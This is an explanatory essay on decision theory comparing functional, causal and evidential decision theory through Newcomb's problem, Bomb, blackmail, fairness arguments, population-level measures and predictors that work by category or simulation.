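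Demski would go further and refuse to consider any decision problem without a well-specified way of getting agents into it. Almost no agent who would take Left ever sees a bomb, so the case barely counts in evaluating her policy. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who attacked FDT in June 2026 in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, replies that a case being rare doesn't make a theory's answer to it any less crazy. The same post gives an example in which the bad outcome isn't rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if it expects that, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit.

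You have been awake for thirty years. If waking up was worth a leg to you, an FDT agent in your position would cut off her leg. She can't dismiss her situation as a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident, because 999 out of every thousand people like her wake up and face this choice. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it makes no sense to lose a leg to make waking up more likely when you are certain that you woke up. Fiona can answer that she gives up the leg in exchange for thirty years of life and everything after it, just as she paid $1,000 to get out of the desert. She is right that the two cases have the same structure. But anyone who recoils from cutting off the leg has to ask whether paying the driver seemed reasonable because of that structure, or just because the price was low and the driver was kind.

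### A dollar for a blackmailer

In Schwarz's hardest case, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and hardly ever threatens people who won't. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. As he understands it, FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. He asks how this is relevant, since you have already received one and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

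A reader objected in 2022 that an FDT agent would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes made mistakes, and that one could calculate how small. Suppose exposure would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens 99% of people who would pay and 1% of people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs 99 cents on average, and a policy of refusing costs $1,000:

pay: 0.99 × 1 = $0.99

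refuse: 0.01 × 100,000 = $1,000

Fiona pays the dollar. If the demand were $50,000, paying would cost her $49,500 on average and refusing would still cost $1,000, so she would refuse. When the demand is $1, she refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate and asked whether the reader denied that there is some rate at which FDT tells you to accept ruin rather than pay $1. There is such a rate, so the calculation shows that these cases are rarer, but doesn't rule them out.

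Another reader argued that if the predictor in each story were perfect, an agent who would refuse would never be threatened, so the situation in which FDT does worse could not arise. Schwarz replied that he had meant the predictors to be fallible. That is the fairer way to set up the case, because with a perfect blackmailer the FDT agent would have no ruinous choice to defend.

Schwarz also describes another way to deter blackmailers. A proud or vengeful CDT agent would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than pay, and people who know this won't threaten her. When she refuses, she gets something she wants. Fiona doesn't want revenge and would like to avoid ruin, but she accepts it because her way of reasoning benefits her in situations other than the one she is in. Schwarz calls the verdict that she should refuse "insane", but admits that he can't prove it wrong from premises that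 both sides share.

### What the driver and the bomb have in common

Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to the traveler at the cash machine. She is certain that she is safe, and she would be $1,000 richer if she walked away. If she cares only about her life and her money, the principle implies that she shouldn't pay. So a critic who uses the principle against FDT in Bomb can't also hold that she is rational to pay because the driver predicted she would. The critic has to say that every selfish traveler who pays makes a mistake, and that a perfectly rational one whose mind the driver can read will very probably die in the desert unless she finds a way to commit herself to paying beforehand. MacAskill accepts this and adds that it is still right to be the kind of person who pays.

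EDT agents must say the same about the desert case. They also have to explain why they would leave the thousand when the other box is closed, take it once that box is opened, and pay a lot to keep the box closed.

A defender of FDT can't dismiss the bomb as an exception, because the same calculation supports paying the driver $1,000 in the city, leaving $1,000 beside an empty box, cutting off a leg and taking the bomb, provided that the predictor is accurate enough and responds to the right hypothetical choice. She could try to accept only some of these choices, perhaps by refusing to follow a policy once carrying it out would mean a severe loss, but the policy's value already includes such losses, weighted by their probability. If she counts them again after she has looked, she is updating on what she sees, and she then needs a reason not to update at the cash machine.

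Under the commitment proposal of 2026, the agent still pays the driver and takes the box with the bomb, but agrees with the critics that both acts are irrational. On this proposal, it is an empirical question whether a real person could stay loyal to her past self even if it meant burning to death.

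## Whether getting richer shows that an agent is more rational

FDT's defenders know that some of its advice looks absurd, but they accept it because, they argue, agents who follow FDT end up with more of what they want. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers end up richer, but they attribute this to what was in the boxes, not to better reasoning. Each side has to say exactly what it is comparing before it can use the winnings as evidence.

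### What an experiment would vary

Greene wants decision theorists to work more like pharmacologists, who vary a treatment, hold other factors fixed and see how patients do. A decision theorist can do this in imagination by varying one thing about the people who face a problem, holding fixed whatever that thing doesn't affect, and working out how much money they end up with. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on which thing she varies.

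If an experimenter varies the act, she starts when people are already facing the boxes. The act doesn't affect the contents, so she holds them fixed, and everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. If she varies the decision theory, she has to start earlier, when people can still adopt one. Their theory affects the prediction, so she can't hold the prediction fixed. Nearly everyone whose theory recommends one box gets $1,000,000, and nearly everyone else gets $1,000.

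Followers of EDT would run a different experiment, in which they vary the act and let the prediction vary with it. Greene points out that this measures a correlation rather than an effect.

| What the experimenter does | Who does better with a closed box | Who does better with both boxes open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varies the act and holds the contents fixed | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
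| Varies the act and leaves the prediction free | One-boxers | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Varies the decision theory | One-boxers | One-boxers |

The familiar claim that one-boxers end up richer is about an imaginary experiment. Nozick's original essay says only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and her confidence implies nothing about what anyone wins. Greene's experimenter therefore stipulates that the real chances match the agent's beliefs, so that no one does badly just because she was misinformed.

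Greene concludes that people who care about causes can agree on how to define expected utility. They disagree about whether to study the effects of acts or of decision theories, and Greene prefers decision theories. False beliefs, poor abilities and bad luck can all keep a person from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if her rationality did so too. Among people with equal beliefs, abilities and luck, the ones who tend to do best should be the most rational.

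The economist Thomas Schelling judged rules by their results in a similar way. He asked people to name heads or tails, telling them they would win a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win more often. Schelling thought that the rule that works best is rational, whatever its justification. But a player who expects her partner to say "heads" does best by saying it too, whereas a one-boxer, by CDT's standard, gives up money she could have had.

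A two-boxer can therefore accept the result of Greene's second experiment but reject the conclusion. Greene needs the transfer premise, applied to theories instead of dispositions, to infer from a theory's success that the act it recommends is rational.

Greene's measure also fails to support some of FDT's advice. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says that comparing winnings would then measure the success of whatever produced her, not of her decision theory. Fiona would still one-box if the predictor had somehow anticipated her reasoning, but she couldn't defend this by appealing to Greene's experiment.

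None of the earlier theories that Greene examines both one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, which are two basic tests. Neither an act nor a theory affects the lesion, so both experiments favor smoking. McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes unless someone warns her in time to make a resolution. Meacham's cohesive theory fails the lesion test on its evidential reading. On its causal reading, its advice about the boxes depends on the probability the agent would have assigned, before she had any evidence, to the prediction still being in the future. With a nearly perfect predictor, she takes both boxes if that probability was below about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that anyone could say what the probability was, and suggests that FDT might avoid the difficulty.

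### Fair problems

Anyone who judges theories by their results has to exclude rigged problems. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. They assume a standard wording of the options, since rewording them could change the choice. This theory usually gives terrible advice. But suppose a reliable predictor rewards people who follow it and punishes everyone else. The alphabetical theorists get rich, but nobody would conclude that their theory is correct. A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's problem favors one-boxers in the same way.

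Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards agents for how they choose, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them for what they choose. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where a being pays people who choose the alphabetically last option because it comes last, but not people who choose it for another reason. Under an Alignment Forum definition of a *fair problem class*, offering $10 to anyone who chooses X is fair, but offering it only to those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet is not.

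On this view, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. "Would do" covers the transparent version, in which an agent may find the box empty because of what she would have done if it were full. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT does better than CDT and EDT across fair problems taken as a whole, and they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which either theory did better than FDT.

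Greene excludes the same sort of rigging, since poisoning all the patients who took a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug was ineffective. Greene also rejects the two-boxer's complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing. If one-boxing is irrational, two-boxers should admit that rational people end up poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the complaint begs the question when used by itself against a new theory. We know that alphabetical decision theory is bad because it gives bad advice nearly everywhere else, but the two sides dispute whether one-boxing is bad advice.

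The definition of fairness has a flaw that Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, so the problem seems fair. But Fiona always does what her copy does, so she always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win. They think we should instead compare her result with how Carl does against a copy of *Carl*. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, and they have no formal test of fairness.

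Schwarz found a more basic difficulty when he refereed their paper. He asked what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behavior. If correlation with her behavior is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. If the outcome *would* have to have been different had she acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what she gets also depends on the contents of a box she can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a sense of "depends" in which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. This objection is more serious than the one in the footnote, because the definition can't count Newcomb's problem as fair without assuming that the prediction depends on the agent's choice in the way FDT says it does.

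### Demons, fathers and a lone defector

In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem. The case tests the requirement that only behavior in the present problem should matter. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays people on the same basis, but set that case aside as unfair. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between Newcomb's Revenge and the original problem, in which the predictor favors people disposed to one-box.

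An accurate demon can give very different amounts to two people who would behave identically in front of his boxes, because he rewards them for something other than that behavior. In the original problem, two such people could get different amounts only if the predictor made a mistake about one of them. This difference matters less if the question is which disposition to have, since a person takes the same disposition into both problems.

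Suppose an agent has probability *n* of facing the original problem and probability *v* of facing the demon, and that both predictors are perfect. She takes both of the demon's boxes in any case, so her expected winnings are:

disposed to one-box in the original: 1,000,000 × n + 1,000 × v

disposed to two-box in the original: 1,000 × n + 1,001,000 × v

One-boxing is the better disposition if *n* is more than about 1.001 times *v*. Fiona can use this calculation too. If she expects to meet such demons more often than ordinary predictors, and the demons model her choice in the original problem, then under FDT she should take both boxes in that problem. Newcomb's Revenge therefore hurts an FDT agent who doesn't expect the demon, but it doesn't show that FDT would be bad advice for an agent who does.

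A reader pointed out that people who reward trustworthiness are more common than such demons. Schwarz answered that dealings based on trust may look like Newcomb's problem only because we assume people want nothing but money, pleasure or less time in prison. Real people also care about one another, their integrity and reputation, and punishing unfair offers.

Schwarz's own version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin shows how much caring about others can change the choice. If both prisoners confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares only about herself does better by confessing, whatever her twin does. But suppose she cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own, and so wants to minimize the total. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent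 and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is now the dominant option, so CDT recommends it. Trustworthy people may therefore prosper without following FDT, and Schwarz says that a choice like Newcomb's, where caring about others makes no difference, practically never comes up.

In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A man who followed CDT but had the same father would stay childless and have a much better life.

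Procreation is harder to dismiss as a case that rewards agents for what they do in a different problem. The father faced the same problem and followed the same theory, so an FDT agent would treat him as something like a twin. One reader objected that each father in the line must have had children for the same reason, back to some ancestor who had no such reason and would have remained childless. Schwarz replied that the father's choice was only probably the same as the son's, so the case is possible. He added that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

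One such sense would include the people who are never born. If the father had followed CDT and had the same preferences as his son, he would have stayed childless, and the son would not have existed to enjoy a better life. The son benefits from following CDT only because his father didn't. But no theory that someone already born adopts can affect his own birth, so he can take that benefit safely, and Greene's experiment supports his following CDT.

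Wei Dai proposed a similar case in which the players are contemporaries. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes it as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with one CDT agent and 99 followers of *logical decision theory*, the family to which FDT belongs. No player can see another's program. The 99 have to cooperate with everyone, because if their shared reasoning led them to defect, they would defect against one another too. The CDT agent defects against all of them.

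Suppose each plays everyone else once, for the same payoffs as in the earlier example of the twins. The CDT agent gets $1,001,000 from every game. Each of the others gets $1,000,000 from 98 games and nothing from the game against her, an average of about $989,900. CDT therefore wins in a problem that its own followers consider fair. If she had followed FDT instead, she would have averaged $1,000,000, so she gained $1,000 a game by following CDT. But if all one hundred followed CDT, each would get only $1,000 a game. A single player therefore earns more by switching to CDT, but the group earns less if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows FDT. Whether "FDT agents do better" is true depends on which of these comparisons one makes.

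### What "the most utility" means

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on one way to measure a decision theory's success. He agrees that a decision theory should help people get what they want. But he quotes passages in which success means the winnings of people who follow a theory, the average over many repetitions of a problem, an agent's expected winnings at some unspecified time, or results "in practice". Elsewhere they count only fair problems. In one passage, Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, is right to choose an act because it does well in hypothetical worlds, though it does badly in the one she observes.

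MacAskill thinks that when Yudkowsky and Soares call a decision theory the best, they mostly mean that it is the procedure that would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime. One objection is that CDT and EDT are usually standards for judging acts, so a theory about which procedure to run isn't their rival. Another is that the best procedure depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether it wouldn't be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopted the "correct" theory and did worse. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on her circumstances and what he knows about them. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes for her and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he did know, he would prefer CDT. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would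 want her to follow any other theory.

Finally, he objects to this measure because no human could apply any of these theories all the time. To make even one choice, the agent would have to consider every possible act and every state of the world she thinks possible, which would take years. The most successful procedure for a person is a collection of rough rules, whichever theory gives the right standard for judging acts.

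Asking which theory has the highest expected utility doesn't help, because each theory calculates it differently. A causal decision theorist thinks two-boxing has the higher expected utility, and an EDT agent thinks the same of refusing to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that dominance is not a neutral test because every theory has its own version of it. MacAskill objects that "utility achieved" has the same defect. Demski removes the ambiguity by scoring policies with the probabilities the agent held before she observed anything, but a CDT agent has no reason to accept that score once she has made an observation.

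Schwarz suggests a different test. He would present agents with a wide range of decision problems, ignore how they came to face them, and see who does better. Selfish CDT agents generally win this comparison. For example, if two agents both see a million dollars and only one takes the extra thousand, she ends up richer. Schwarz admits he can't prove that this test is better, and an FDT agent will object that it ignores the main benefit of her theory, that she gets to face better problems.

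FDT's defenders don't treat every difference in average results as evidence either. Levinstein and Soares discuss a case called Murder Lesion, in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that calms their nerves but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, which scores −30 because the despot takes revenge. Only one in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit, which scores 10. Not shooting scores 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, so shooters average about −17.

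Levinstein and Soares nevertheless describe a version in which FDT recommends shooting. Some people in this version have brains that make them shoot or hold fire whatever FDT recommends. The rest follow FDT's advice, and only a fifth of these followers have the lesion, so their average score from shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Levinstein and Soares say that people who shoot may do worse than people who don't, but only because of factors that FDT can't control.

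That is a good reply, but it resembles the two-boxer's claim that people who choose as she does are poorer because of something her choice can't affect. FDT's defenders can answer that the predictor's forecast, unlike the lesion, depends on what their theory recommends. The difference in winnings can't establish this by itself, because people who choose differently fare differently in both cases, and FDT's defenders accept this as evidence in only one. Levinstein and Soares don't rest their case on Newcomb's problem, where they say intuitions are too divided to settle anything.

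### Imposing a theory on a whole population

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, June 2026) proposes a less ambiguous measure. Sjölander complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without saying how they measure success. Sjölander imagines an official who can make everyone in a population follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education or regulation. On this measure, the best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average utility, E(U(d)), where U(d) is the utility a randomly chosen person would get if everyone followed theory *d*.

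Sjölander assumes that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider, and that a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. The second assumption rules out, for example, CDT making people miserable by making them too introspective. Given these assumptions, Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and that a new theory, *personal decision theory*, does at least as well as any other.

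Under personal decision theory, each agent should choose the act that would be best for her in particular. Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act that would be best on average if everyone in the population did it. Suppose that smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, and that each person scores 1 for the choice that suits her and 0 for the other. The average score is 0.6 if everyone follows CDT, because they all smoke, and 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory, because each person makes the choice that suits her.

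The proof is less impressive than it sounds because it assumes that agents have correct beliefs, which requires much more knowledge under personal decision theory than under CDT. A CDT agent needs to know the population averages, but a personal decision theorist has to know exactly how each act would turn out for her, and it isn't surprising that someone who knows this chooses well. The contrast with CDT is also partly a matter of definition. A CDT agent normally uses everything she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some philosophers had always understood CDT as a theory about the individual's own utility.

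Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption. A theory may affect the agent's winnings through the prediction as well as through her act, for instance if it shows in her eye movements or brain activity. Write *x* for the thousand dollars and *z* for the million. Sjölander's measure is then:

E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − P(a forecast of two-boxing under d))

CDT and personal decision theory both recommend taking two boxes, while EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if the official imposes CDT instead of EDT. Imposing CDT gives each person an extra *x* but costs her *z* × Δ on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 at the usual stakes.

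If the predictor is right about 99% of people under either theory, Δ is 0.98, and people who follow EDT average $990,000 while those who follow CDT average $11,000. If the forecast doesn't depend on the theory, Δ is zero and CDT's followers average $1,000 more than EDT's. Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone. FDT would then do as well as EDT when it recommends one box. A theory that recommends choosing at random might do better still, though not under Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize.

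Two-boxers can accept all of this. The cutoff of 0.001 is the same as in Nadia's decision about whether to bind herself on Monday, because the official also acts while there is still time to affect the prediction. An official who followed CDT would therefore make everyone else follow EDT if that moved the forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the official could act only after the predictor had filled the boxes, Δ would be zero, and the best theory to impose would be one on which people take both boxes.

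## How the predictor predicts, and why it matters

Fiona takes one box because she thinks the predictor modelled her reasoning, but she can't infer that from its 99% record. MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor can do well while knowing very little about how anyone reasons. It might only ask people where they are from, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It might look up how people have behaved before. Or it might have painted the thousand-dollar box green, knowing that green is Fiona's favorite color and that she will struggle to leave a green box behind.

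The predictor's method doesn't matter to an EDT agent as long as her choice is good evidence about what is in the closed box. FDT seems to require more. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor has built some representation of the agent, and say that a merely statistical correlation doesn't amount to subjunctive dependence. If the predictor asked an FDT agent only for her nationality, her answer would have been the same even if her decision procedure had produced a different output. So she should treat the contents of the box as fixed and take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

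MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem its defenders use to motivate it. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that they would lose much of their case, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

The objection seems right about one argument for one-boxing and wrong about another. One-boxers also end up richer when the predictor goes by nationality, but FDT agents take both boxes in that case and miss out. As Neal says, if the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" has any force against CDT, it has equal force against FDT here. But someone who came to FDT through the two-calculators example has no reason to be embarrassed about two-boxing when nobody has calculated what she would do. Yudkowsky and Soares use both arguments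 and give more weight to the one about winnings, so the objection does weaken their case.

MacAskill's example of past conduct is less clear. If Fiona has faced the same boxes before, with the same beliefs and goals, her earlier choices came from the procedure she is running now. Under FDT, supposing that the procedure returns something different today means supposing that it returned something different then, so the record depends on her procedure much as a model of her would. A record of what she buys at the supermarket doesn't depend on that procedure in this way. Most real records fall between these two cases, because people learn from one occasion to the next.

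The predictor's mistakes can give Fiona some evidence about its method. Suppose it has made forecasts for 100 Scots, 90 of whom took one box, and for 100 English people, 90 of whom took both. If it filled the box for every Scot and for nobody else, it was right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, as a good judge of character might be, but wrong about all ten Scots who took both boxes. A predictor that also identified those ten must be using something besides nationality. If it had also foreseen what people would do after reading an argument that was new to them, Fiona would have better grounds for thinking that it follows people's reasoning. Finer categories could still explain such a record, so she will rarely be certain.

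### When she isn't sure of the method

Suppose Fiona gives probability *m* to the predictor's having used a model of her reasoning that is 99% accurate. Otherwise, she thinks, it consulted some record that has nothing to do with her reasoning, and she puts the chance that this record led it to fill the box at *r*. An FDT agent uses the same *r* for both choices:

one box: 1,000,000 × (0.99m + r × (1 − m))

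two boxes: 1,000,000 × (0.01m + r × (1 − m)) + 1,000

The terms with *r* cancel. One-boxing is better when 0.98m × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which means *m* must be above 1 in 980, or about 0.001. If Fiona thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor modelled her, one-boxing is worth $8,800 more to her than two-boxing.

A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever *m* is. An EDT agent may take one box even when *m* is zero, because she also counts any correlation between the record and her choice. If the record correctly classifies 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, that correlation alone makes one-boxing worth $799,000 more to her than two-boxing.

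At the usual stakes, FDT and EDT give different advice only to someone who is nearly sure that nobody has modelled her. This makes MacAskill's objection somewhat less important in practice, since few people facing the choice would know the predictor's method that well. The threshold depends on the money, though. If the visible box held $100,000, *m* would have to be above about 10% for FDT to recommend that Fiona one-box. Her uncertainty also doesn't settle what she should do, in principle, if she knows that the predictor only asked for her nationality.

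### Predicting people by category

EDT and CDT give conflicting advice in Newcomb's problem once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. In a paper of August 2026, the statistician Neal explains how someone with plenty of money and few scruples could predict much more accurately than that with present-day methods. He disagrees with the many philosophers who have treated the problem as science fiction, such as Arif Ahmed, who writes that no real person has ever faced it or ever will.

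The predictor begins by sorting people into categories. Neal illustrates this with four yes-or-no attributes: whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 centimeters tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimeters. Together they make 16 categories. The attributes needn't influence anyone's choice, as long as people in different categories tend to choose differently.

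Next, the predictor has to find out how many people in each category would take one box. Asking them is unreliable, because people may choose differently when the money is real. So it deceives a sample of them by saying that they are facing a predictor with, say, 80% accuracy, perhaps bribes others to pose as earlier participants, and watches what the sample chooses. If their choices show that it could achieve 80%, it can start making genuine forecasts. If not, it tries lower figures on new samples until it can achieve the accuracy it announces.

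In Neal's simplest example, 80% of the population belong to a group in which only 5% of people one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor simply forecasts whatever most people in each group choose, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it has to randomize. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger group, which makes it right about 77.0% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth about $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing about $231,000. In a second example, with three groups, the best accuracy the predictor can reach is 70.7%.

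It is harder to make sure that the participant can rationally apply that 77% to herself. If she knows which group she is in and how often the predictor fills boxes for that group, she learns nothing more from her own choice, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Neal finds this flaw in a story from *The philosopher's paradox*, in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her box is empty.

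Neal's solution is to keep participants ignorant, for example by predicting from brain measurements or gene variants that they don't know about. EDT can still recommend one box if participants know a little about their group. Suppose the predictor is 70% accurate, and a participant knows that her group makes up a fifth of the population but has no idea how its members choose. On Neal's assumptions about her prior beliefs, she should think the forecast about her is 63.1% likely to be right. If she were in the larger group, she should think it 71.7% likely. Both figures are high enough for EDT to recommend one box. But she also knows many private things about herself, such as an odd religious upbringing or a clever argument that has just occurred to her, and these might convince her that she isn't typical of her group. Neal grants that nobody can rule this out.

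A 1992 psychology experiment gives some idea of how accurate a real predictor could be. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, who had just played a series of Prisoner's Dilemma games, that a program from MIT had analyzed their play and predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem worth about a dollar. There was no such program, but 65% of them took only one box. Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule based on people's earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people.

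### One forecast for everybody

Neal thinks that people should take both boxes when the predictor works by category, and he leads up to this through two simpler problems.

Neal starts from the smoking lesion, but supposes that everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts. The lesion causes cancer and also influences which decision rule people find convincing, so people who have it tend to reason as CDT does and smoke. Since everyone has the craving, an EDT agent can't use hers to tell whether she has the lesion, and her decision is real evidence about her health. Neal would smoke anyway, because abstaining does nothing to the lesion.

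The second is his *impersonal Newcomb problem*, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, say the adults of Toronto. If most of them would take one box, it puts a million in every closed box, and if most would take both, it leaves every box empty. A participant knows that 80% of Torontonians would choose the same way, but not which way. She considers the two possibilities equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that the majority does too is

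0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both, there is an 80% chance that the majority does too. The expected value under EDT is therefore $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing.

Yet nobody in Toronto gets richer by taking one box. The opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, and in both cases two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor, because each person treats her own choice as a sign of what the majority does. But the two-boxers end up richer, so the taunt about who is rich counts against the one-boxers.

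Predicting by category amounts to running several impersonal problems side by side, since the predictor treats everyone in a category alike. The approximate average winnings in Neal's example with two groups are:

| | People who take one box | People who take both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group (5% one-box) | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group (55% one-box) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Whole population | $770,000 | $231,000 |

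In each group, two-boxers do better by $1,000. In the population as a whole, one-boxers do better by more than $500,000, but only because most of them come from the smaller group, whose boxes are full. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A participant who doesn't know her group can treat choosing one box as evidence that she belongs to the smaller group, but the choice doesn't move her into it.

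Real categories would be messier. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the two communities differ in religion, diet and favorite books. The predictor might have used church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. A participant can't tell which of these is connected with her choice, or how. Neal argues that if she knew the exact connections, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true for every possible set of connections, he concludes that she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know them. He suspects that people one-box partly because the causes are so hard to picture.

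An EDT agent will reject that last step. Ahmed answers a similar argument by saying that the agent's choice is a symptom of what is in the box before she learns the connections, but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems and can solve them differently. Neal's example doesn't refute this, but it does show that one-boxers can be richer on average even though one-boxing made none of them richer. That makes their winnings a much less appealing argument for one-boxing when the predictor works this way.

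Fiona will probably take both boxes here too. Neal considers whether FDT could still recommend one box. The predictor learned about her category by watching earlier people choose, and some of them may have had decision procedures like hers. If she imagines her own procedure giving a different output, perhaps she should imagine that they chose differently as well. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Demski takes a related idea more seriously. Suppose a Scottish agent takes both boxes because of a fairy tale she read as a child, and a tenth of all Scots do so for the same reason. If she imagines choosing one box, she might have to imagine that they would too. Demski adds that changing the choices of a tenth of Scots may not be enough to alter the forecast.

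### You may be the simulation

Neal doesn't believe that a predictor could ever become nearly perfect by sorting people into categories. Someone's choice may depend on whether she recalls a particular memory while thinking, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in, to predict her choice correctly.

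The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. A predictor who can reliably foresee your choice must therefore have access to everything about you that might affect it, and so must in effect have another copy of you. He calls the prediction problem "you-complete".

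If the predictor works by running a copy of you, you can't tell while you are thinking about the boxes whether you are the person or the copy. If you are the copy, the predictor sees what you do before it fills the real box, so your choice affects the contents through ordinary cause and effect. Aaronson, who would take one box, says this is the only justification for doing so that makes sense to him.

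Suppose you think it equally likely that you are the real participant and that you are the simulation, and that in either case you want the real participant to get as much money as possible. If you are real, taking one box loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000. CDT then values one-boxing above two-boxing by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

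The dominance argument no longer applies, because two-boxing is better in one of the two situations you might be in and one-boxing is better in the other. CDT would recommend one-boxing as long as you thought the probability that you were the simulation was above 1 in 1,001. Neal suggested this argument for one-boxing in 2006, and several other writers have proposed versions of it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the same calculation.

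The argument makes the prediction depend on the agent's choice, as FDT does, but in a different way. Cooper and colleagues stress that the agent influences either her own physical choice or the prediction, depending on who she is, and never both. Fiona supposes that one output settles both at once. Neal's figures reflect this difference, since the participant and her simulation each add $499,500 by choosing one box. Together they add $999,000, the full difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

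To defend one-boxing this way, Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system that works in the same way as your mind has experiences like yours, whatever it is made of. If a simulation had no experiences, you would know you weren't the simulation, because you do have experiences. Neal would then treat the simulation as another category predictor and take both boxes.

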